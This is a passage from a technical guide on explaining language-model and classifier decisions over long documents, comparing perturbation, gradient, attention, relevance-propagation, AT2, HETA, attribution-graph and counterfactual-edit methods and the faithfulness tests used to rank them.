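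### How random search beat LIME

Hase and colleagues, who made the out-of-distribution argument against scores from broken text, also compared explanation methods, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model. They used BERT classifiers and up to 500 texts from each of six datasets, and averaged the results over selections of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. LIME used 996 passes to compute its scores and four to test them. It did best among the methods that score each word, ahead of two gradient-based methods.

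They also tried *random search*, which uses no theory of word importance. For each permitted number of words, it draws random selections, runs the test on each, and keeps the one with the best result. On the five datasets in the main comparison, each with two kinds of training, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 cases, by up to 21.5 percentage points. The exception was on the dataset with the longest documents, which averaged about 480 words. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better in 7 of the 10 cases.

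Random search has an advantage because it selects words using the same measure that Hase and colleagues report. It also had 1,000 passes for each selection size, while LIME used one ranking for all four sizes. But even with 250 passes per size, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 7 of the 10 cases. A search that swaps one word at a time and keeps any improvement beat LIME by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness.

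Hase and colleagues recommend searching for explanations instead of scoring words when the model has been trained on altered copies. They discuss an objection based on a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to keep the answer "more 8s", so a search for a small sufficient selection could return one digit, even though the model counted all of them. Hase and colleagues reply that if the best selection under a measure looks like a bad explanation, the problem is the measure, not the search. That seems right, but it is also a good reason not to define faithfulness as sufficiency.

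When models were trained on altered copies, random search's comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points, and its sufficiency on one dataset worsened by 17. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find selections that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model wasn't trained on such fragments. The ranking of the methods also changed on BoolQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Random search scored 56 on comprehensiveness to LIME's 52 with ordinary training, but 32 to LIME's 36 with training on altered copies.

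Published rankings of explanation methods deserve less trust than their precision suggests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports that its method won 40 out of 40 faithfulness tests on two datasets. Each test uses one of two measures, and both assume that removing high-scored text should make the original answer less likely. These results are good evidence that the method predicts the effects of deletion better than its rivals, but they are not 40 independent confirmations that its explanations are right. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised a comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations on intact text. A ranking is more convincing if it includes random search as a competitor and holds under two different rules for replacing removed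 text.

### AOPC on long documents

Averaging over every removal hides serious mistakes in long documents. Suppose ten words in a 1,000-word text contribute equally to the output and the other 990 contribute nothing. A perfect ranking has an AOPC of 0.996. A ranking that puts the ten words in places 41 to 50 still gets 0.956, even though its top ten words are all irrelevant. A random ranking gets about 0.5.

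We can solve this by stopping the test where the reader stops reading the explanation. If we average over only the first ten removals, the perfect ranking scores 0.55 and the other scores 0. Liu and colleagues similarly removed at most 100 words in their Focus-LIME experiments on contracts.

Edin and colleagues address a different problem, which is that the best and worst possible scores vary between models and texts. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They therefore rescale the score:

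$$\text{normalised AOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

In the four-word example, the possible scores range from 0.50 to 0.75 for model A and from 0.35 to 0.90 for model B. Normalising therefore changes a score of 0.70 to 0.80 for A and 0.64 for B. In the paper's experiments, normalising changed the order of the models but rarely changed the order of explanation methods for a single model, so someone choosing between LIME and SHAP for one classifier can usually skip it. Normalising also doesn't fix the 1,000-word example, where the bad ranking still gets 0.96.

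The range of possible AOPC scores depends on how the evidence combines. If any one of ten passages is enough for a decision, the output falls only at the tenth removal, so the AOPC is 0.1 in every order. If the decision needs all ten, the output falls at the first removal and the AOPC is always 1. A score of 0.1 may therefore come from repeated evidence in the document, and normalising can't help, because the highest and lowest possible scores are the same.

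Finding the range is also slow. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues use a *beam search*, which extends a few promising orders one word at a time. When it kept the five best orders, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT on a data-centre graphics processor. The number of model calls grows with the square of the length, so 2,000 tokens would need about 20 million calls for each limit of the range, compared with 32,000 for 80 sentences. For models trained on one news dataset, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five.

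Some newer tests for large language models keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its score, instead of using a cut-off. They then measure how much the distribution of possible next words changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods that give higher scores overall. In a 1,000-word prompt, the test keeps about 600 words for a method whose scores average 0.6 and about 100 for one whose scores average 0.1, even if both methods rank the words identically.

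They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text on average. This leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. On Llama and Mistral models, their gradient-based method then did well on the comprehensiveness version of the test, but no method was consistently best on the sufficiency version. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs are still unrealistic because the test replaces removed words with zeros, which was one of the worst replacement rules in Hase and colleagues' BERT experiments.

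### Agreement with people

Another approach compares the top words with evidence people have marked. This measures *plausibility*, or how right an explanation looks to a person. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", as the one in the LIME paper did. A faithful explanation would list "Posting" and score badly. An explanation could score well by listing "God" and "Bible" instead, which would hide the classifier's reliance on "Posting".

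Human marks are still useful for checking whether a narrowing method found the relevant clause of a contract, or whether a model relies on the evidence it should. Before using them for the second check, we need another reason to believe the explanation is faithful.

### Planting a signal with a known effect

The most direct test creates a case in which the right answer is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with invented words that never occur in the original data:

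1. Copy some of the training texts, insert the invented words at random positions, and set each label according to those words. These copies add 20% to the training data.
2. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on texts that all contain the signal. The first should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than chance. This confirms that the first classifier uses the signal and that nothing else in the texts predicts the label.
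4. Run the explanation method on the first classifier and count how many of the planted words reach the top of the list.

The table gives the results for LIME and BERT on film reviews, with removed words replaced by an "unknown word" token. Each figure is the share of top places that went to planted words, counting only the top place for the first signal and the top two for the others. The short reviews average 20 tokens, and the long ones are about ten times as long.

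| Planted signal | Short, 100 copies | Short, 3,000 copies | Long, 100 copies | Long, 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| A word that counts only if another is present | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Two words whose order decides the label | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

When a single word decides the prediction, LIME finds it almost every time. It does clearly worse when the prediction depends on two words together. Extra perturbed copies of the text help most on the long reviews, but going from 1,000 to 3,000 copies added little. Deleting words gave worse results on average than replacing them with a token.

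A method that fails this test is unlikely to do well on subtler evidence. Passing the test proves less, because the reviews are far shorter than a contract and a planted word that determines the label is unusually strong evidence. A model may also behave differently on texts without such a word.

Users who can't train the model can try a smaller version of the test. They add a sentence that should change the model's answer, confirm that it does, and run the explanation with the settings they intend to report. If the added sentence doesn't rank near the top of the explanation, they have little reason to trust the rest of the ranking.

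### Retraining without the top words

A final kind of test avoids out-of-distribution inputs by retraining the model without the top-scored words. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random words, the top words carried information that the model needed. Pham and colleagues used this test to compare filling in words with deleting them.

This test can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful when the text contains redundant evidence. If two words are equally informative and the first model used only one, the retrained model can switch to the other and lose no accuracy. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore remove a tenth of the words at a time and recompute the scores with the retrained model after each round. The second word should then score highest and be removed next. Their data included hospital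 notes averaging about 2,200 words. On the notes for diabetes, one gradient-based method looked faithful only when they recomputed the scores this way.

Results on one task didn't carry over to another. That same method scored 57% on the diabetes notes and 1% on similar notes for anaemia, using the same type of model, on a scale where 0% means no better than random.

The main obstacle to using the test on LIME and SHAP is the amount of computation, because it needs an explanation of every document in every round. Madsen and colleagues left SHAP out as infeasible for this reason. With 10,000 documents, ten rounds and 5,000 copies per explanation, LIME would need 500 million model calls. Removing words can also reveal the label. If the test deletes "bad" from negative reviews only, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the retrained model can learn that. Above all, the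 test evaluates a type of model on a dataset, so it can't confirm an explanation of a particular model's decision.

### What to report with an explanation

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose that studies report those assumptions using a checklist. For a long document, a short record is enough to let someone else repeat the explanation and judge it. Here is an invented one for a LIME explanation of a customer's complaint:

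| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Classifier version 3.2; probability of "refund", 0.91 on the full text |
| Unit | Distinct word; 300 units; no narrowing and no words filtered out |
| Replacement rule | Mask token, one for each removed word |
| Budget and settings | 5,000 altered copies per run; bandwidth 25 |
| Seeds and stability | Seeds 1 to 5; top-ten lists overlap by 76% on average |
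| Fit on fresh copies | $R^2$ of 0.78 on 500 copies not used for fitting |
| Comprehensiveness | Removing the top three words lowers the output to 0.35; removing three random words lowers it to 0.88 on average |
| Sufficiency | The top three words alone give 0.62 |
| Second replacement rule | With deletion, the same three words come first and the output falls to 0.41 |

If the user shortened the document first, the record should show which passages they kept and whether removing the rest changed the answer. For SHAP, it should also identify the estimator and show whether it reached its limit on model calls. The record should include failed checks too. For example, if removing the top three words had lowered the output only to 0.87, a reader would need to know that before relying on the list.

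## Using gradients or attention instead

A user with access to a model's weights can score the tokens in a document without removing any of them. Several methods derive these scores from the model's internal calculations on the intact text, which already involve every token. They need only one or a few passes, whereas LIME makes 5,000 by default. Keeping the text intact also avoids most of the trouble with broken grammar. However, these methods don't work through a vendor's interface that returns only answers or probabilities.

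### What a gradient measures

A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The *gradient* records how fast the model's output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. One backward pass through the model computes it for all the tokens together. The plain gradient score of a token is the total size of its part of the gradient. *Gradient times input* multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient before adding them up:

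$$g_i=\sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, and $f$ is the model's output. For a linear model, the sum equals the amount the output would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a variant that takes the length of the vector of products instead of their sum. A length can't be negative, so this variant doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the decision.

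A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, but a word is either in the document or not. The gradient can therefore be zero for evidence that the decision depends on. In the earlier example with ten passages, we can let $x_i$ run from 0 (passage $i$ absent) to 1 (present). If any one passage is enough, a simple model might output the sum of the ten values, capped at 1. If the decision needs all ten passages, the model might output the product of the values.

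| | Any one of ten passages is enough | The decision needs all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each passage | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each passage | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With all ten redundant passages present, the sum is 10, far above the cap, so a small change to any passage has no effect. The plain gradient therefore gives the same scores as leave-one-out and also misses redundant evidence.

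### Integrated gradients and the absent word

*Integrated gradients* deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a *baseline*, an input that stands for having no information, and ends at the real text:

$$\text{IG}_i=\sum_k (x_{ik}-x'_{ik})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ik}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the distance along the path. For the redundant passages, the gradient is 1 over the first tenth of the path and 0 afterward, so each passage scores 0.1. For the joint passages, the gradient rises from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.1. These scores equal the Shapley values in the earlier table, so they also fail to distinguish the two cases. Like SHAP's scores, they add up to the output for the document minus the output for the baseline.

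Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses 20 steps and takes the embedding of the end-of-text token as its baseline, or starting point. Other baselines include a list of zeros, a padding token and a mask token. The choice of baseline defines what an absent word is, as the replacement rule does for LIME and SHAP. With the mask token as the baseline, integrated gradients would reproduce Hase and colleagues' example, in which "pleasant" scores +0.3 after one training run and −0.1 after another.

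The path is also a problem because its intermediate points blend each word's embedding with the baseline, giving inputs that no text could produce. Although the method starts from an intact document, most of its steps use these out-of-distribution inputs.

### Noise over thousands of tokens

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results of simple gradient methods partly to *gradient shattering*. This means that in a deep network, the gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs, so part of each attribution score is noise.

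On a long document, the way a method adds up token scores strongly affects the result. Suppose noise gives each token a score of about 0.001 in either direction. Adding absolute values gives a 200-token paragraph a total of 0.2 from noise alone, as much as an important word might score. If the method keeps the signs, most of the noise cancels and the total is about 0.014. Adding absolute values is common, and Wang and colleagues did so when they found that gradients performed worse than Shapley values on long documents. Integrated gradients also performed worse than LIME in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

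### What an attention weight is

Attention lets a model decide how much to draw on each position in the text. In the simplest design, a network reads the document and produces a *hidden state* $h_t$ for each position, a list of numbers that describes the token there and its context. The model then gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average:

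$$h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$$

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies a hidden state, and the product depends on both, so the weight alone doesn't measure the importance of word $t$. A position with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 before weighting adds 0.06 to the output, less than the 0.18 added by a position with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0.9. The hidden state may also hold information about other words. In "not good", the state at "good" can already include the negation, so a high weight there doesn't show that "not" had no effect. Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it.

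This is much more complicated in a modern language model, which has many layers, each with several *attention heads* that compute their own weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a user who wants one score per token has to combine 1,024 weights.

### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposed two requirements for treating attention weights as explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. The paper mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text in order, on classification, question answering and natural language inference.

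Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On two sets of hospital notes, which average 1,858 and 2,188 tokens, its rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with both measures was between 0.38 and 0.47. Attention therefore put about 70% of word pairs in the same order as the other measure, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network whose hidden states each came from a single word, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the hidden states mixed information from different words.

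However, Kendall's tau is a poor measure of agreement at the top of a long list. If ten words matter in a 2,000-word note, only about 1% of word pairs include one of them. If two methods put those ten words first in the same order and ranked the rest at random, tau would be about 0.01.

Jain and Wallace tested the other requirement by changing a trained network's attention weights and keeping the rest of it fixed. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". They found different weights that put the attention on "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would mislead a reader, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible.

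Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about correlation but rejected this argument. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each document, so no trained model had produced them. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer an explanation without being the only possible one.

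If a long hospital note mentions diabetes ten times, a model could attend to any of the ten mentions and reach the same decision. The attention weights may then be interchangeable because the note is repetitive, and they could still correctly show which mention the model used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. In the first, they forced the model to weight all positions equally. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, on the grounds that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. The score fell most on the two sets of hospital notes, by 0.07 for diabetes and 0.04 for anaemia. They then trained eight models from different random seeds to measure how much attention varies when no one deliberately alters it. It varied a good deal for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights for those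 notes less remarkable.

For the remaining two tests, they trained an *adversary*, a complete model rewarded for making the same predictions as the original with different attention. Such models existed, but their attention differed less than the weights Jain and Wallace had set by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, to find out which weights helped it classify. The table shows its F1 scores:

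| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights carry information about which words matter, and the adversary's weights are mostly much worse. But on anaemia, the dataset with the longest documents, the adversary's weights work just as well. So on at least one set of long notes, two models with the same predictions can have different but equally useful attention weights.

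Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention tracks the importance of hidden states better than the importance of the input words, which fits the problem of mixed states. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries with different attention for question answering and inference, but failed. Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to anyone who colours a document with raw attention weights. But the weights contain usable information, and newer methods extract it by including the rest of the model's calculation or by learning which heads to use.

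### Passing relevance back through the model

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and divides it among the parts of the layer below, then divides each part's share among the layer below that, until it reaches the tokens. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in each layer are meant to add up to the output. For the linear parts of a network, the rule is

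$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, $W_{ji}x_i$ is what unit $i$ contributed to it, $z_j$ is the total of such contributions and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose three units contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.4. The total is 0.8, so they receive 0.3, 0.15 and −0.05.

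Attention isn't linear, because the model multiplies weights computed from the text by content that also comes from the text. Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, has rules for this case. When the model multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the relevance. This split equals their Shapley values if "absent" means zero, so the method still contains a choice of baseline, which users are unlikely to notice.

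They compared methods by removing tokens in order of importance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measuring the area between the two curves. For questions about short passages, they checked how often the top-scored token was part of the correct answer. Higher is better throughout:

| Method | Film reviews (Llama 2 7B) | Wikipedia text (Llama 2 7B) | Questions (Mixtral 8x7B) | Questions (Flan-T5-XL) |
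|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention combined across layers | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The same, weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Suppressing tokens in the attention layers | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

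Combining attention across layers does worse than random scores on the film reviews and Wikipedia text. Integrated gradients does much better than gradient times input on Llama but very poorly on Flan-T5, so it isn't a safe default for every model. AttnLRP comes first or ties for first in every column.

The comparison doesn't include LIME, and Achtibat and colleagues found that SHAP's Kernel estimator took too much compute to run on the language models. On images, the Kernel estimator scored 4.71, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass whatever the document's length, while even simple perturbation needs one pass per token. But the film reviews and question passages are short, so the evidence for AttnLRP's speed on a 6,000-word contract is stronger than the evidence for its accuracy there.

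*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of relevance propagation for these models ignore *positional encoding*, the information about where each token is in the text. As a result, some relevance is lost and the shares no longer add up. This could plausibly affect the explanation of a contract in which the order of clauses decides which one prevails.

### Learning which attention heads to use

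In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the observation that some attention heads are far more informative than others. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, an American football report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated text. When they averaged attention across all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

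Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient for each head. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the passage while the model writes its answer. To find the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they take 2,000 training examples and make 32 altered copies of each, blocking attention to a random half of the tokens. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict the model's outputs on these copies. The result is a surrogate model like LIME's, except that it serves every document instead of one.

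Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes through the model. Each explanation then takes less than half the time of a single pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per explanation for similar quality, so AT2 uses less total compute after roughly 2,000 explanations.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on news summaries and three kinds of question answering, including questions about Wikipedia articles of up to 20,000 characters (roughly 3,500 words). For both single tokens and whole sentences, AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention, and roughly matched surrogates fitted to many altered copies of each document. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, so a user may not need thousands of contracts to train AT2 for contracts.

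Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 doesn't capture interactions between tokens. Another limitation is that its coefficients are trained to predict what happens when about half the text is missing, which makes AT2 a fast approximation to perturbation. The tests also measure the effects of removing text, so AT2's good scores don't show that perturbation itself gives the right answer.

### Second derivatives in HETA

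Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address flat regions with second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient itself changes. Their score for token $i$ combines three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the word being predicted, adjusted for the size of the content the token passes on. $S_i$ measures the second derivatives, and $I_i$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when a mask replaces the token. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

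Second derivatives help where the output is level at a single point and curves away from it, as $x^2$ does at zero, but not where the output is flat over a wide region. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with $\log(1+e^z)$, whose gradient almost vanishes when $z$ is very negative. At $z=-10$, the gradient and the second derivative are both about 0.00005. For the ten redundant passages, the second derivatives are exactly zero and masking one passage doesn't change the output, so HETA would still give every passage a score of zero.

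HETA also loses much of the speed advantage of gradients, because calculating $I_i$ takes a separate masked run for each token. Pramanik and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens in most experiments and 2,048 in the longest, and they acknowledge that the method becomes slower and less efficient on long text.

HETA's reported lead is large. On a soft version of comprehensiveness, tested with the model GPT-J, it scored 10.3, against 2.05 for the next best method, 1.87 for integrated gradients and 1.42 for ContextCite. Huang and Chan pointed out that soft tests of this kind can favour a method for the overall size of its scores, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in the rankings. Another test takes the share of the total score that falls on the relevant half of a text and subtracts the share that falls on the other half. By the paper's definition the result can't exceed 1, yet the reported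 results for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. Until someone explains or corrects these figures, they are weak grounds for choosing HETA over a simpler method.

### Following influence through written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which creates a problem for all of these methods. The answer may depend mostly on the model's last step, which itself depends on the document. A method that measures only the document's direct effect on the answer can miss passages that had a large indirect effect.

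The attribution graphs in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, a December 2025 paper by Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz, trace the indirect effects. Any attribution method can supply the scores for how much each generated sentence drew on every earlier sentence. The graph sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence. Suppose the answer draws 20% on clause A and 80% on an intermediate step, and that step draws equally on clauses A and B. Clause A's total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and clause B's is 0.4. The direct scores alone would have been 0.2 and 0. For a whole text, with the shares in a matrix $A$, the totals are

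$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting negative scores to zero keeps the totals stable, but it also removes any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of influence and don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

Their experiments also compare integrated gradients with removing sentences, before the graph is applied. The table covers arithmetic problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the share of the original sentences that receive a suitable part of the total score, and higher is better. The deletion score is the area under the curve as the top-scored sentences are removed, and lower is better.

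| Model | Coverage, integrated gradients | Coverage, removal | Deletion, integrated gradients | Deletion, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.262 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.191 | 0.310 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.195 |

Gradients do better on coverage and removal does better on deletion, each for three of the four models. Both measures are biased toward the method that does better on them. The deletion test favors removal because it repeats what that method does. Coverage accepts a real sentence if its share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the real sentences split the score equally. In the paper's example, every second sentence is irrelevant, so an explanation that scored all the sentences equally would give each real sentence half of that equal split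 and get perfect coverage. Integrated gradients may do well partly because it spreads its scores widely.

Adding the graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gain was largest for the removal methods, whose direct scores had missed many of the sentences used in early steps. These results therefore support tracing indirect influence more strongly than they support any particular way of measuring it.

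### Models that select a passage first

All the methods so far explain a model after someone has trained it. A *select-then-predict* model builds the explanation into the decision. One network, the selector, reads the document and picks a passage. Another, the predictor, sees only that passage and makes the decision. During training, the two networks try to minimise

$$\text{prediction error on the passage}+\lambda\times\text{length of the passage}$$

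where a larger $\lambda$ produces shorter passages. The selected passage is a rationale, and it comes with a guarantee that no score can offer: the predictor can't have used the words it never received. The rationale is therefore sufficient for the decision by construction. It need not be comprehensive, because if ten passages state the same fact, the selector can pick one and leave the other nine unmentioned.

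The guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which processes the whole document. Because the two networks train together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of paragraph. For example, it could use the whole contract to determine whether a customer is entitled to a refund, then select a paragraph about delivery addresses for every refund and one about opening hours for every refusal. The predictor would learn this code and make accurate decisions, but the rationales would be useless to a reader. Long documents make such codes easy to form because a choice among 60 paragraphs can carry almost six bits of information, while a yes-or-no decision needs only one.

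A developer can make it harder for the selector and predictor to use a code by training the predictor separately on randomly chosen passages, so that it learns what the words mean before it is paired with the selector. If this predictor is much less accurate on the selector's passages than the jointly trained one, the original pair was probably using a code. The developer can also test whether people can make the decision from the selected passage alone. Neither check explains why the selector picked one passage over another, and that choice may depend on text the reader never sees.

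A system can approximate this design without training a new model. On HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages among several distractors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to keep the highest-scored passages and had the model answer again from those alone, which improved the answers. If a system reports the second answer, the discarded passages can't have influenced it directly. They could still have influenced which passages were kept, since AT2 calculated its scores while the model had the whole text.

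### When to use each method

Perturbation is the only one of these methods that works on a closed model behind an interface, and narrowing the document first makes it practical. With an open model, the best method depends mostly on how many explanations are needed. A company that explains thousands of decisions by one language model can train AT2 once and then get scores with very little computation. For a handful of documents, AT2's 64,000 training passes aren't worthwhile, and AttnLRP is the better choice if its software supports the model. Integrated gradients suits models that AttnLRP doesn't support, provided that the top words stay the same when the baseline changes. Raw attention weights and plain gradients are too unreliable to report on their own.

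If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, an attribution graph should be built from the scores, whichever method supplies them. Someone designing a new system that must show its evidence should consider a select-then-predict model, because it shows the passage its predictor used. Such a model can't explain a decision that another model has already made.

The fast methods also work well as a first step before the slow ones. AttnLRP can rank the paragraphs of a contract in three passes, and LIME can then score the words in the top few. Afterward, the user should remove those paragraphs together and run the model again to check whether the same evidence appears elsewhere.

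## Using counterfactual edits instead

A score shows how much a word affected the output, but not what the word would have to become for the decision to change. A counterfactual edit shows this directly. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define it as the closest text that gets a different decision:

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

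Here $x$ is the original text, $f(x)$ is the model's decision on it, and $d$ measures the distance between two texts. Running the model on the edited text shows whether the decision changes. It is impossible to try every possible text, so in practice people settle for a small edit without knowing whether it is the smallest.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gives an example from a medical exam. The question asks for the first dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, for a 50 kg man who may have a blood clot in his lung. With the stated volume of distribution of 60 mL/kg and target concentration of 0.5 units/mL, the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical language model, chose that answer. When asked for a small change that would make 3,000 units correct, the model raised the weight to 100 kg, and it answered 3,000 units when given the edited question.

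LIME would have deleted the weight, leaving a question with no answer. The output would probably have changed, but only because necessary information was missing. The counterfactual edit leaves a normal exam question and shows that a heavier patient gets a larger dose. It changes the meaning on purpose, whereas any change in meaning from deleting words is an unwanted side effect.

### How MiCE searches for an edit

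Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, developed an early method for finding such edits automatically. It uses a second model, the editor, which is a version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps in text:

1. Take texts from the classifier's training data and mask 20% to 55% of the tokens in each, choosing those with the largest gradients.
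2. Put the text's label in front and train the editor to restore the missing words, so that it learns which words go with which label.
3. To explain a decision, mask the tokens with the largest gradients in that document, put a different label in front, and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways.
4. Run the classifier on the results. Use a binary search between 0% and 55% to find how little masking is enough to change the decision.
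5. If no version changes it, keep the three most promising and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

In one favourable film review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 turned the classifier's decision from positive to negative, although all the praise remained. LIME might also have given "7/10" a high score, but the edit shows that the rating could outweigh everything else in the review. Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. To make reviews negative, MiCE removed ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 unusually often, which suggests that the classifier relied heavily on them.

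The search took about 15 seconds for an average review of 230 tokens. Each round after the first required 180 filled-in texts and 180 classifier calls.

### Polyjuice's controlled rewriting

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits independently of the model under study. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion, and put blanks where the change should go. GPT-2 writes the new version, and a filter discards results that are much less probable than the original. For "It is great for kids", the negation setting can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

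*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes its edits without using the model being explained. The user then runs that model on the finished edits and picks out the ones that change its decision. This search is less direct than MiCE's, but it also finds edits that should change the decision and don't. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice has to learn from pairs of original and edited texts, which don't exist for many tasks.

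### Flip rate, size, fluency and meaning

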